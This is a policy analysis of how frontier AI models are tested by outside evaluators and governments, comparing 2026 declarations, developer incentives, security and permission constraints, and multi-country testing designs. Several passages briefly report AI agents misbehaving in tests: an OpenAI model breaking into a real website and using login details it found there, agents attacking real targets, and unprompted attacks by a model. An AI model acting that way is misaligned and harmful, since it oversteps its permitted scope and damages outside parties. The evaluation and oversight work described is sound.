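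The guide is mainly for new evaluators who run existing automated tests. It leaves out safeguard tests, most matters specific to AI agents, tests of whether a model misbehaves unprompted, and studies of how much a model helps a person carry out a task. It therefore does not yet cover much of the work that governments do before a release. For example, the jailbreaks that led Anthropic to redesign its filters came from safeguard testing, and the attacks by GPT-6 Astra came from a test of unprompted misbehaviour. According to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the members will pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

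### Who signed the two declarations

On 21 September 2026 the Finnish president's office published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), a joint statement by national leaders and ministers. Its 22 signatories come from 20 countries and the European Commission, and include the leaders of Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Norway, Singapore, South Africa and Spain. Other leaders can still add their names, which may explain why Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries a day later. At that point the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed. No company signed, since the Call is a set of requests from governments.

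Seven weeks later, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, brought about 50 leaders, executives and researchers together, some in Paris and some by video. The result was the Paris Declaration of 9 November, also known as the Paris Call. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists these signatories:

- **Governments:** Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom.
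- **Companies:** Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia.

The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), which went online a day earlier, does not list Japan, Sierra Leone or Britain, but it does list four civil-society organisations and a tenth company, Sakana AI of Japan. The Canadian government noted that the list was still open, so the three governments probably joined later. It is not clear why Sakana AI is missing from the Dutch list.

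The wording differs slightly too. In the Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), the signatories call for urgent results in "transparency, incident reporting, risk management and verification". The Canadian version omits verification, the only item that involves checking whether companies keep their commitments.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. Of the six companies behind the White House Accord, only Anthropic and OpenAI are on the Paris list.

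### The two texts compared

| Subject | Call for Control, September | Paris Declaration, November |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Companies should adopt safety protocols with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" | No specific promise |
| Outside evaluators | Qualified evaluators should get "sufficient access to assess risks" | Developers will support qualified independent evaluators, with several qualifications |
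| Standards | Governments and regional bodies should coordinate common standards | Governments, researchers and developers will establish a common framework |
| Publication | More transparency | Signatories will publish non-sensitive findings in a standard format and create a shared repository |
| Incidents | Shared reporting of serious incidents | Signatories will share information and explore whether a cooperation mechanism would help |
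| Other countries | Every region should have access to expertise and "trusted evaluation" | The International Network can make methods and results more accessible |
| International institution | UN members should explore creating one | Not mentioned |
| Models in training or internal use | Not mentioned | Developers will be able to shut them down |

Neither text sets a deadline or a penalty.

The Call is stronger on access, but its wording is loose. The leaders ask "companies to develop" protocols that include mandatory testing, which could be required by law or only by a company's own policy, which the company could later drop. They do not define "sufficient access", and they ask UN members only to "explore" an institution that would set standards, enable verification and convene governments when a model crosses a danger threshold.

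In Paris, the signatories made one promise on evaluation that is not qualified by "as appropriate". They committed to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities have set or recognised, under those authorities' supervision and with "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation". The strength of this promise depends on the country. It could reinforce the code of practice in the EU, but developers have nothing to comply with where the authorities have set no standard.

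The Paris Declaration also goes further than the Call in some respects. Developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks and to work towards independent oversight of their internal governance. Governments promise whistleblowers a confidential way to raise concerns about systemic risks. But Macron described the outcome too favorably when he wrote that everyone had committed to better independent and public evaluation of the most advanced models. The French group CeSIA objected that the text is too weak.

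### The clause on existing arrangements

The developers' own promise on outside testing is heavily qualified. They will support the evaluation of their models by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". As in the Seoul commitments, each company can decide what is appropriate. The reference to existing arrangements is a further limit, and it favours evaluators who already have access.

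Suppose Heron's developer has an agreement with the American government and a contract with METR. Kenya's institute has seen how badly some safeguards work in Swahili and asks for two weeks with Heron before its release. The developer can refuse without breaking its promise, because it already supports qualified independent evaluators under its existing arrangements. Kenya's institute would then have to wait until Heron's release to test it.

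The developer could still agree to Kenya's request under the clause, but the new access would have to fit around existing arrangements. If the US government expects to test American models before foreign governments do, a developer could count that expectation as an existing arrangement too. If the White House repeated its request to hold models back from UK AISI, Britain could not easily use this clause to object.

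The clause may reflect practical constraints rather than cynicism. A company whose contract covers secret tests or another party's confidential material cannot simply promise the same access to every qualified evaluator. An open-ended promise could also lead all nine governments to ask at once for weeks of testing on a copy of the model without safeguards.

A more favourable reading is that existing practice is a minimum. If Heron's developer ended all outside testing next year, critics could argue that it had broken with the practices it promised to respect. This reading would give some protection to the partnerships of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but it would not require any outside testing from a signatory that has never had an outside tester.

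### What a common framework and repository could add

The framework and the repository are more promising, because they could help countries that get no early access. The signatories plan to support the framework with common technical standards, tools and methods. They name hacking, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats as priorities, so the framework would have to cover much that the Network's guide leaves out.

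The repository could contain attack methods, testing tools, risk assessments and results. Suppose three institutes each give Heron the same 100 practice break-ins, with its safeguards off. Canada reports 35 successes, Japan 28 and France 46. Without further details, nobody can tell whether one of them made a mistake. The repository would show that Japan stopped each attempt earlier than Canada did, and that France allowed ten attempts at each break-in and counted it as a success if any of them worked. All three results could be right, and once Heron is public, a fourth country could repeat whichever test suits its purpose.

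A standard format could also require each report to state the exact version of the model, whether the safeguards were on, and the dates of access, which the o1 report left out. The public could then see which promises of early access a developer had kept.

The repository has three problems. One is that developers could train their models on the published test tasks. NAAIMES recommends keeping the questions or answers private for this reason, so the signatories could publish the settings, the results and a few examples instead. Canada's institute has argued for a similar approach, which is to be as open as possible about methods but not about dangerous data or working jailbreaks.

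The signatories also have to decide what they meant when they agreed to publish "non-sensitive" findings from "our evaluations". If "our evaluations" includes tests that METR runs at a developer's invitation, the agreement could weaken the developer's power to block a report. If it covers only tests that signatories run themselves, the developer's contracts can stay as they are.

The third problem is who will contribute. The United States is not bound to contribute anything, and its centre has stopped publishing its capability reports. Britain, Canada, France and Japan belong to the Network and have signed the Paris Declaration, so they could start without waiting for the others. But the declaration provides no host or money, so they would have to choose a host and fund it themselves.

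### The UN deadline and the British G20 presidency

On 23 November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, with independent oversight, as Al Jazeera reported in *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*. His appeal is more urgent than the Call for Control, in which the leaders asked UN members only to explore an institution and set no deadline. The Secretary-General cannot require governments or companies to act on it.

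Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 falls largely within the same year. Stanciuc reports that in September the prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement on AI during the presidency. After the Paris meeting, the British government planned to take international AI standards to the G20, Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports. This fits the business secretary's argument that Britain should seek international agreement instead of passing its own law on testing.

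The G20 includes the United States, China and India, none of which is listed as a signatory of either declaration. Unlike the Paris Declaration, a G20 agreement could include the home governments of most frontier developers. But the G20 works by consensus, so the United States could insist on wording as cautious as the Paris clause, or refuse to discuss access at all. Kenya and Norway, which both signed the Call for Control, are not G20 members in their own right.

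Britain could therefore aim for something narrower than a general agreement on AI, such as public notice of any request to withhold a model and a guaranteed minimum number of testing days. UK AISI had neither protection in September. Both would do less for a country whose institute has never had early access.

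## Why access has stayed with a few evaluators

Since 2023, developers have promised outside testing in public pledges, memoranda, private contracts and a White House accord. The EU and Illinois have made some outside evaluation mandatory. The table compares these arrangements and the International Network's joint exercises on six questions.

| Arrangement | Who tests? | When? | How deeply? | What does the public see? | What follows a bad result? | Who can stop it? |
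|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public pledges, 2023–24 | Outsiders the company picks | Mostly unspecified | Unspecified | The company's own account | At Seoul, a promise to stop above limits the company sets | The company |
| US testing agreements | CAISI and other federal agencies | Before and after release | Often with reduced safeguards | Detailed results for only a few models | The developer decides what to fix | The developer or the US government |
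| UK AISI's partnerships | UK AISI | Before release, if the developer agrees | Sometimes with safeguards off | Selected results | The developer decides what to fix | The developer or the US government |
| Private contracts | METR, Apollo Research and a few others | Before release, or after an incident | From questioning the model to working inside the company | Whatever the contract allows | The developer decides what to fix | The developer |
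| White House Accord | An auditor the company hires | No date to finish | Unspecified | No duty to publish | A report to a board committee | The company, with no set penalty |
| EU code of practice | Qualified evaluators the developer appoints | Before release in the EU, with two exceptions | "Adequate" access, which can include the model's internal activity | Some results, after a limited delay | The AI Office can order changes, impose fines or restrict the model | The developer, if an exception applies, or its home government |
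| Illinois law | An auditor the developer hires | Every year from 2028 | Company records, but not necessarily the model | A summary and a redacted report | The attorney general can seek penalties for violations | Not the developer, while the law stands |
| International Network exercises | Members' institutes | Apparently only after release | Mostly questions to open models | Detailed methods and scores | No planned consequence | The institutes, where the model is open |

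Under the pledges, the testing agreements, the contracts and the Accord, the developer decides who can test its models and how to respond to the findings. Of the arrangements in the table, only the EU's allows an authority to order a developer to correct a model. Evaluators with more access also tend to publish less. CAISI has tested unreleased models with reduced safeguards and published little, while the International Network has published its methods in detail but seems to have tested only models that anyone could use.

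The deepest access has gone to very few evaluators. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues gave four examples of evaluators with deeper access than usual: CAISI and METR, which are American, and UK AISI and Apollo Research, which are British.

### A small model of the developer's choice

A developer might stop at two evaluators even if it values outside testing, as an example with made-up numbers shows. Heron's developer can invite four evaluators, and it expects a benefit of 12 from an American agency, 7 from a private non-profit, 4 from a Japanese institute and 3 from a Kenyan institute. The benefits fall because each additional evaluator finds fewer problems that the others have missed.

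Each evaluator delays the launch, which costs the developer 3. Each also has a 1% chance of leaking something worth 200, which is an expected loss of 2. The developer invites an evaluator if:

benefit > cost of delay + (probability of a leak × loss from a leak)

The right-hand side is 3 + (0.01 × 200) = 5 for each evaluator. Inviting the agency and the non-profit is worthwhile, and gives the developer a net gain of 19 − 10 = 9. The Japanese institute would bring in 4 and cost 5, so the developer turns it away, however good its work is.

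Shared procedures, such as a standard contract, could cut the cost of delay to 1. Secure facilities could halve the risk of a leak.

| What changes | Cost of delay | Expected loss from leaks | Cost per evaluator | Evaluators invited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 |
| Shared procedures only | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3, with the Kenyan institute breaking even |
| Secure facilities only | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2, with the Japanese institute breaking even |
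| Both | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Neither, but deeper access raises the possible loss to 500 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 1 |

With both improvements, the developer invites all four evaluators and its net gain doubles to 26 − 8 = 18, so it has a selfish reason to want the improvements.

The last row shows why it is hard to make testing both deeper and more widely shared. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify claims about whether people can keep control of a model. But deeper access also gives each evaluator more to steal, so a developer will want fewer evaluators. The row somewhat overstates this effect because it holds the benefits constant, when a deeper test should also find more.

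The developer also counts only its own benefits. If Kenya's government and citizens gained 6 from their institute's test, the total benefit would be 9, above the cost of 5, but the developer would still decline.

The order of the four isn't fixed, either. In the International Network's 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, only one other member outside the exercise's leadership contributed new tasks. If Heron's developer were about to launch a payments assistant in East Africa, it might find Kenya's institute more useful than another team of hacking experts.

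### Evidence on delay and leaks

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that longer tests take up the developer's staff time for supervision and can delay a release. Worries about competitiveness delayed the American executive order on early access, and its review period shrank from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed it.

Before evaluators can work inside a company, its staff may have to vet them, issue laptops, set up a supervised room and negotiate an agreement. Charnock, Williams and colleagues suggest contract templates and a single liaison at the company to reduce this work. These measures would probably help new evaluators most, because METR and UK AISI have already been through the process several times.

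Nobody has published a good estimate of how likely an evaluator is to leak something, but access given to outsiders has already led to a breach. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model in April 2026, on the day of its limited release, through access the company had given to a contractor. Someone who stole an evaluator's login could do much the same.

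Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, sort the risks of outside access into seven categories, including theft of the model, stolen login details, and access that continues after a test should have ended. They find that developers restrict access because they worry about these risks, and that evaluators therefore lack the information they need. Google supported the work, and developers have an interest in stressing the risks, but the workshops behind it also included evaluators and independent security experts.

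*Closing the AI Security Gap* places the developers' own security at roughly level 3 on a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. That level is enough to disrupt attacks by criminal gangs but not by well-resourced states. An evaluator therefore doesn't need perfect security to avoid being an easier target than the developers.

Other industries let outsiders see valuable secrets under controlled conditions. Charnock, Williams and colleagues describe how the European Central Bank's inspectors work in a lockable room at the bank they are inspecting, with read-only access to its systems. In American patent cases, experts read a company's source code on secured computers and cannot take copies. With strict enough limits, an embedded evaluator might pose less risk than an employee, who can often leave and immediately work for a competitor.

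Working on site is harder for institutes that are far away. UK AISI could afford an office in San Francisco, while a small institute would have to send some of its few specialists abroad for weeks. Remote tools could eventually help. One is the secure enclave, a protected area of a computer that can let an evaluator run tests without seeing the model's weights. But according to Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, these tools are still too slow and cumbersome for large-scale use.

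### Permission from the home government

The model assumes the developer is free to choose who gets access. Even a quick and secure institute would still need the US government's permission for early access to an American AI model. If the government refused, the institute would not get that access, however much the developer stood to benefit.

Such a refusal can extend to individual employees. The export directive that made Anthropic switch off two models in June 2026 applied even to the company's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). If Anthropic had been able to keep the models running for Americans, an American evaluator would have had to keep its foreign staff from using them. An extension of access therefore has to cover the individual testers as well as the institution that employs them.

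The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* identifies the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 as the most likely basis. This law lets the Commerce Department privately inform a company by letter that it needs a licence for a particular activity. The department has regularly sent such letters about semiconductor sales to China, but the article describes the breadth of the Anthropic order as unprecedented.

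The European Commission had only recently gained access to Anthropic's latest models when the directive arrived, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). So even a developer that gives a new public body access may not be able to maintain it.

Later that month, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small group of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. The request to withhold models from UK AISI followed in September. A developer that planned a test with a foreign institute in the spring could hardly have predicted whether the test would still be allowed in the autumn.

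*Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) concludes that access to frontier AI is a privilege that the producing country can withdraw within days, even from its allies. Few countries can escape this by building their own models, since two countries control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI. The paper recommends that other governments negotiate guarantees of access, among other measures.

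Secrecy rules make it harder to negotiate such guarantees. The American threshold for a "covered" model is classified, so a foreign institute can't easily tell whether the model it wants to test is covered. Ruberry reports that groups from the left and the right have asked the administration to publish its testing framework. Publication would also let foreign institutes find out whether they might qualify as trusted partners.

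### Too few people to do the testing

The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes its evaluation team as one of the largest in the world, but the institute assessed only 30 models between 2023 and 2025, by Hurel and colleagues' count. It pays less than private companies do, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn that it must not overstretch its technical staff. Embedded assessments could worsen the shortage of testers at first, because they need the same people.

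Members of the International Network don't necessarily get practice at running tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* examines what each member did in the three joint exercises. The institutes that led an exercise always ran the models. Australia, France, South Korea and the EU's AI Office also ran models in at least one exercise, but no document records Kenya or Canada doing so in any. Money alone can't explain this, because Canada is a rich country. The records don't show whether Canada and Kenya wanted a larger role.

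Kenya's institute has a permanent team and a multi-year mandate but, on the public record, no dedicated computing power. It would need less hardware to test a closed model, which runs on the developer's machines, but it would still have to pay to use the model or get free access, as METR does.

Computing power is not always the main obstacle. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* also covers twelve evaluation projects concerning Africa, including a Spanish-led study of AI for fetal ultrasound that needed only one consumer graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, but African institutions neither designed the evaluation nor carried out the analysis. When African researchers designed an evaluation but did not control the resources it ran on, they achieved partial independence at most. As the paper acknowledges, this is partly a matter of definition, because it counts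 the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. None of the twelve projects reported access to a model before its release.

These shortages affect the quality of testing everywhere. In the agent exercise, automated graders were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Swahili. Software may therefore be least able to replace trained evaluators in the languages that have the fewest of them.

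### Competition and legal liability

How much a delay costs a developer depends on what its rivals do. Woodward and Rogoyski describe an industry in which developers carry heavy debts, have no lasting advantage over one another, and compete to be seen as the leader. Each evaluator's delay costs Heron's developer 3. Suppose 2 of that comes from customers who go to a rival in the meantime. If the rival has to wait just as long, the cost falls to 1. That saves the developer 2, the same amount that shared procedures would save.

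Voluntary testing also puts cooperative developers at a legal disadvantage, because a court can demand an evaluator's records, and a competitor that lets no evaluators in has no such records. It is also unclear who pays if a test harms an outsider. OpenAI (2026) describes a hacking exercise at the security firm Irregular in which the fictional target had the same name as a real website. The test environment was supposed to be cut off from the internet, but someone had misconfigured it. OpenAI's model broke into the real site and used login details it found there. OpenAI's account doesn't settle who would have to compensate the owner.

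UK AISI's own test went wrong in the same month, and one of OpenAI's models was involved in 2 of the 19 events that the institute identified. The institute discovered the activity on 28 July and told OpenAI on 3 August. OpenAI then announced a review of its terms for outside testing, covering isolation from the internet, login details, monitoring, when a test must stop, and how evaluators report incidents. The review could make OpenAI more cautious at first about whom it invites, although clear terms would eventually help new evaluators.

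Developers also have to worry about what a government will do with a finding. Before Anthropic released Fable 5, the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking its safeguards. The export directive came three days after the launch, as RUSI notes. Anthropic said the letter contained no details of the security concern and that officials had given only verbal evidence of a narrow way around the safeguards. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the technique exposed a few minor, known flaws. The government has not published its account, so outsiders can't judge whether the finding was more serious.

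This uncertainty could undo the gains from better procedures and security. Suppose each evaluator has a 1% chance of producing a finding that leads to a recall, and a recall would cost Heron's developer 300. This adds an expected cost of 3 to the reduced cost of 2, so each evaluator costs 5 again and the developer goes back to inviting two. A recall may be the right response for the public if a model is dangerous, but a developer that can't predict which findings will lead to one has a reason to avoid evaluators who might find something.

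### Six conditions for extending access

An arrangement that brings in more evaluators, or more developers, would have to meet six conditions:

1. The developer's home government gives permission. It needs to specify in advance which foreign evaluators can test which models, include their staff of other nationalities, and give notice if it changes its mind.
2. The evaluator has security that the developer accepts. It has to protect the model from thieves, and protect outsiders from the model.
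3. Evaluators use comparable methods, so that one country can rely on another's result without repeating the whole test.
4. Competent staff run the tests, with enough use of the model to finish them.
5. The delay has a limit, ideally the same one for competing developers.
6. Everyone knows in advance what follows from a bad result, including who hears about it, who can delay the release, and how the developer can challenge the finding.

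Permission is the only one of these requirements that an evaluator can't meet with money or good organisation. In September, UK AISI had skilled staff and a long record of working with developers, but it still depended on Washington for permission. Kenya's institute would need permission too, along with more practice at running models and a way to pay for their use.

The other conditions can conflict. If three institutes each took the 20 business days that the EU code suggests, one after another, Heron's developer would wait 12 weeks. Testing at the same time would cut the wait to four weeks, but three organisations would have access to an unprotected version of Heron at once. Comparable methods would ease the conflict, because if Canada tested Heron's hacking ability, Japan could rely on the result and either test something else or skip its own test.

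The rule on what happens after bad results is probably the hardest to agree on. If every evaluator could block a release, developers would invite as few as possible. If evaluators could only send the developer a report, governments would get little protection. For embedded assessments, Charnock, Williams and colleagues recommend a compromise in which a senior employee is accountable for the response and the company publishes which recommendations it will follow. Serious concerns that remained unresolved would go to the board, and then to a government body if the board didn't resolve them. Evaluators from several countries would also have to agree on which government that should be.

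## Designs for testing by several countries or an international body

Governments could share the work of testing frontier models in at least four ways. One national institute could test a model and give the others a report. Several institutes could agree to accept each other's results. Testers from different countries could work as one team. Or a treaty could set up an international agency with its own inspectors. Each design has to meet the same conditions for extending access, starting with permission from the developer's home government.

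### One institute tests for the others

Suppose five countries want to know, before Heron's release, how well it can break into computer networks. They choose a lead institute, most likely the one in the developer's home country. The other four send it their questions and some private test tasks. The lead runs all the tests, then circulates a draft report with its settings, scores and samples of the model's work. Its partners have a few days to challenge the results or ask for a rerun. Each government then decides for itself how to respond.

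The Bletchley statement comes closest to a proposal for AI, as it gives each government a role in testing models from its own country. But it doesn't provide for a shared review, in which partners could question a result before the model's release.

The main attraction is speed. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that each institute working alone needs four testers for ten working days to test Heron. In a shared review, the four partners each assign two people and finish in five days.

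| Arrangement | Working days | Days of staff time | Institutes that handle the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five tests, one after another | 50 | 200 | 5 |
| Five tests at the same time | 10 | 200 | 5 |
| One lead test of ten days, then a five-day shared review | 15 | 80 | 1 |

Developers with close rivals are unlikely to voluntarily accept testing that takes fifty working days, or ten weeks. The lead test and review take three weeks and less than half the staff time. Testing by all five institutes at once is faster still, but it means that five institutes have access to an unprotected model at the same time.

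However, one test would find fewer flaws than five separate tests. If each institute had an independent 60% chance of finding a particular flaw, five tests would have a 99% chance of finding it. In practice the gap would be smaller, since several institutes use the same software and would tend to miss the same things. Adding the partners' private tasks to the single test would narrow the gap further. For example, Kenya's institute could contribute tasks in Swahili and learn how Heron handled them without having access to the model.

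Medicines regulators already share work like this. A company that wants to sell certain drugs across the European Union sends a single application to the European Medicines Agency. Experts from two national regulators lead the assessment, and colleagues from the other countries comment. The agency's committee has up to 210 days to reach an opinion, not counting pauses while the company answers questions. The European Commission then makes a decision that applies in every member state.

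Regulators in Australia, Canada, Singapore, Switzerland and the United Kingdom have a looser arrangement called the Access Consortium. They divide a drug application among themselves and review each other's sections, but each country makes its own decision. This is the closer model for AI, because no authority could decide on behalf of all five countries in the example.

The comparison with medicines fails partly because a drug company must hand over its data before it can sell a drug, while few governments outside the EU have similar power over an AI developer. Medicines regulators also mainly assess trials that the company has already run, on a drug that will stay the same after approval. AI testers need to test the model themselves, and the developer may update it a week later.

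Having one institute lead the testing would help limit delays and security risks, but that institute would need permission both to test the model and to share its findings. If the American centre led, some results could be classified, and its partners would receive only what the US government chose to release. The agreement should therefore specify, before testing starts, the minimum contents of the report, including any concerns the developer has not resolved.

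### Accepting each other's results

Under mutual recognition, institutes agree in advance to accept test results from any qualified member. They don't have to negotiate a new arrangement for each model, and no institute is the permanent lead.

The institutes could start with one kind of test, such as an attack on a simulated company network. They would agree on the number of attempts, the tools, the amount of text the model may use and how to grade the results. Each would then run the test on the same open model, and those whose scores matched closely would qualify. The developer of Heron could have it tested at any qualified institute, and the others would accept the result unless they gave a written reason for refusing.

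The International Network's pilot showed why the trial run is necessary, since the American and Singaporean institutes first got scores 6.5 points apart on the same mathematics problems. Results from 2026 are more encouraging. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rated the Chinese model about equal to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at hacking. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reached the same conclusion on short hacking tasks. On a longer simulated attack, however, GLM-5.2 only matched the older Opus 4.5. Institutes that get similar results on one kind of test may therefore still need a separate agreement for another.

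The methods for some important tests are still in draft. For example, NIST says the American centre is taking public comments until 22 February 2027 on its guide to measuring how much a model helps a person do something dangerous.

No government appears to have published a full plan for mutual recognition of frontier AI tests, though some parts of one exist. Illinois can already treat a federal rule as equivalent to its own. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for private auditors, with several tiers of certificate and endorsements for specialities. Governments could accredit their institutes in the same way, so that one might qualify for hacking tests and another for testing safeguards in several languages.

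Developers might choose the most lenient institute. Assigning institutes by rota could prevent this, as could requiring the institutes to decide which of them runs the tests.

Aviation has the most developed system of this kind. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, countries recognise each other's certificates of airworthiness if the issuing country's standards at least match the international minimum. Authorities such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) have more detailed agreements for new designs. When one authority certifies a design, the other validates that decision, focusing on selected features instead of repeating all the work.

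Regulators' trust in one another's certifications broke down over the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA had certified the aircraft after delegating much of the work to Boeing's own employees, and other authorities had accepted the result. After two crashes killed 346 people, China, the EU and others grounded the aircraft in March 2019, before the United States did. The EU's regulator, EASA, did its own review before allowing flights to resume in January 2021, two months after the FAA did. Members of an AI agreement would similarly need a way to quickly suspend recognition of one another's test results, and enough expertise of their own to judge when to do so.

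Aircraft are easier to certify than AI models. Engineers have had decades to agree on what makes an aircraft airworthy, while AI institutes are still working out how to test agents. An aircraft manufacturer also can't change an approved design without further approval. An aviation authority can ground a foreign aircraft, but a small country that refuses to recognise Heron's test may go without Heron, with little loss to the developer.

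Mutual recognition would keep delays short and give only one institute access to the model at a time. It would do little for an institute without experienced staff, which would not qualify at first. Qualified institutes would also still need permission to test. If the US government allowed only the American centre to test a new model, the other institutes' qualifications would be useless for that model.

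### One team from several countries

A pooled team would combine testers from several institutes. Each of the five institutes could nominate two people, and the developer and its home government would vet them. The ten testers would agree on a plan, work at the developer's office for ten days and write one report, in which any of them could record a disagreement. This would use 100 days of staff time, half as much as five separate tests would, and no institute would take the model back to its own offices.

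Nobody quoted so far has proposed a standing team of this kind drawn from governments. The closest proposals are for embedded assessment and for consortia of specialist auditors, which Brundage and colleagues recommend where no single organisation has all the expertise an audit needs. A government version could combine British hacking specialists with Singaporean or Kenyan testers who know how safeguards fail in other languages.

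The developer can limit what the visitors take away in several ways. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that expire automatically, permissions limited to each tester's task, and logs of who opened which file. An interface can also let testers use some information from inside the model without giving them its weights. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the team, under a stricter confidentiality agreement, and using AI to summarise documents too sensitive to share directly. Using AI summaries needs care, because the model that summarised transcripts for the Hugging Face investigators made mistakes about what the agents had done.

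Secure remote access could bring in testers who can't spend weeks in California. Heron would stay on the developer's machines, the institutes' private tasks would stay hidden from the developer, and each side would see only the agreed results. CAISI has signed a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for this purpose, to study how evaluators can test AI when the model, the data or the test must remain confidential. But Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues point out that secure enclaves require everyone involved to be online at the same time, and for testers in California, London, Nairobi and Tokyo, no hour falls within everyone's working day.

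This design is the best for building skills, because a new institute's staff would learn beside experienced testers. It also removes most of the difficulty of making methods comparable, since the team uses one set. But it is the most vulnerable to a loss of permission. If the United States issued another order like the June 2026 ban on foreign users in the middle of a test, most of the team would have to leave.

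### A treaty body with inspectors

An international agency could give outside inspection a legal basis in many countries at once. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Each government would regulate its own developers, while the new agency would harmonise the national rules and monitor whether governments applied them. The agency would also promote research and share the benefits of AI, which would give countries without frontier developers a reason to join.

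Belfield would build the agency in five phases. National institutes would first evaluate frontier models, then develop their International Network. Governments would use AI summits to agree on safeguards, here meaning the rules and checks that countries accept. The agency would then start monitoring compliance. Finally, it would try out audits and inspections of data centres.

The incentive to take part is access to advanced AI chips. Under a parallel Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import them only if the agency had certified its system for regulating frontier AI. A registry would give each chip a unique identifier, and random audits would check that chips were where their owners claimed.

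Inspectors would also look for secret training. In one method Belfield describes, an auditor sends coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. If a chip doesn't respond in time, it may be in use for an unreported training run. The auditor learns only whether the chip is in use, which protects the company's secrets.

Belfield thinks AI may be easier to control than nuclear technology in that fewer companies are involved. An agency could concentrate on five to ten very large companies, and many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three suppliers, whereas each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Belfield accepts that the case for the agency would be much weaker if developers found ways to train frontier models on far fewer chips, or on chips scattered across many sites.

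In October 2026, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a narrower international body. It would set standards for containing models capable of cyberattacks and keep a registry of serious incidents, which it would eventually make public, according to the Reuters report *Around 400 researchers call for international body to enforce safety standards* (2026). The scientists want developers to isolate such models from outside networks at first, under independent oversight. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents mainly reflect engineering failures.

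A registry would be much easier to start than an inspectorate because it needs incident reports, not access to models. It might have helped other testers learn from the details of what happened in July 2026, when UK AISI's and OpenAI's agents both accidentally attacked real targets within weeks of each other.

An AI inspectorate that saw only the models and data centres on a company's list would miss any that the company left off. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had a similar problem. Its inspectors compare countries' declarations of nuclear material with measurements, seals and camera footage. Before 1991 they concentrated on declared sites, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside those sites. The agency later gained wider powers in countries that accept an additional protocol, including the power to visit undeclared sites at short notice.

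However, nuclear inspectors can measure physical material. If eight kilograms of plutonium go missing, roughly the amount the IAEA associates with one bomb, the records no longer match the stock. A thief who copies Heron's weights leaves the original in place, so a similar check would not reveal the theft. Inspectors who count chips may learn that a large training run took place, but not what the resulting model can do, so an AI agency would need skilled testers as well as inspectors.

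The Non-Proliferation Treaty also requires only countries without nuclear weapons to accept inspection of all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers, which include the United States and China, choose which sites to offer for inspection. An AI treaty that exempted the same countries would miss most frontier developers. The chip incentive is weakest for the United States and China, since the United States is unlikely to deny itself chips and American export controls have already given China a reason to make its own.

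The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons may be a better model. Its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants in member countries, including the United States and China, and follow procedures that protect trade secrets. But American law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and the United States would probably insist on a similar exception for AI.

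### How the designs meet the conditions

| Condition | Lead institute | Mutual recognition | Pooled team | Treaty body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Home government's permission | For one institute, and for sharing its report | For whichever institute does the test | For every tester, whatever their nationality | In the treaty, probably with a national-security exception |
| Security | One institute handles the model | One institute handles the model | The model stays with the developer | The agency must satisfy every country it inspects |
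| Comparable methods | Partners check the lead's methods | Essential from the start | The team shares one method | The agency sets the methods |
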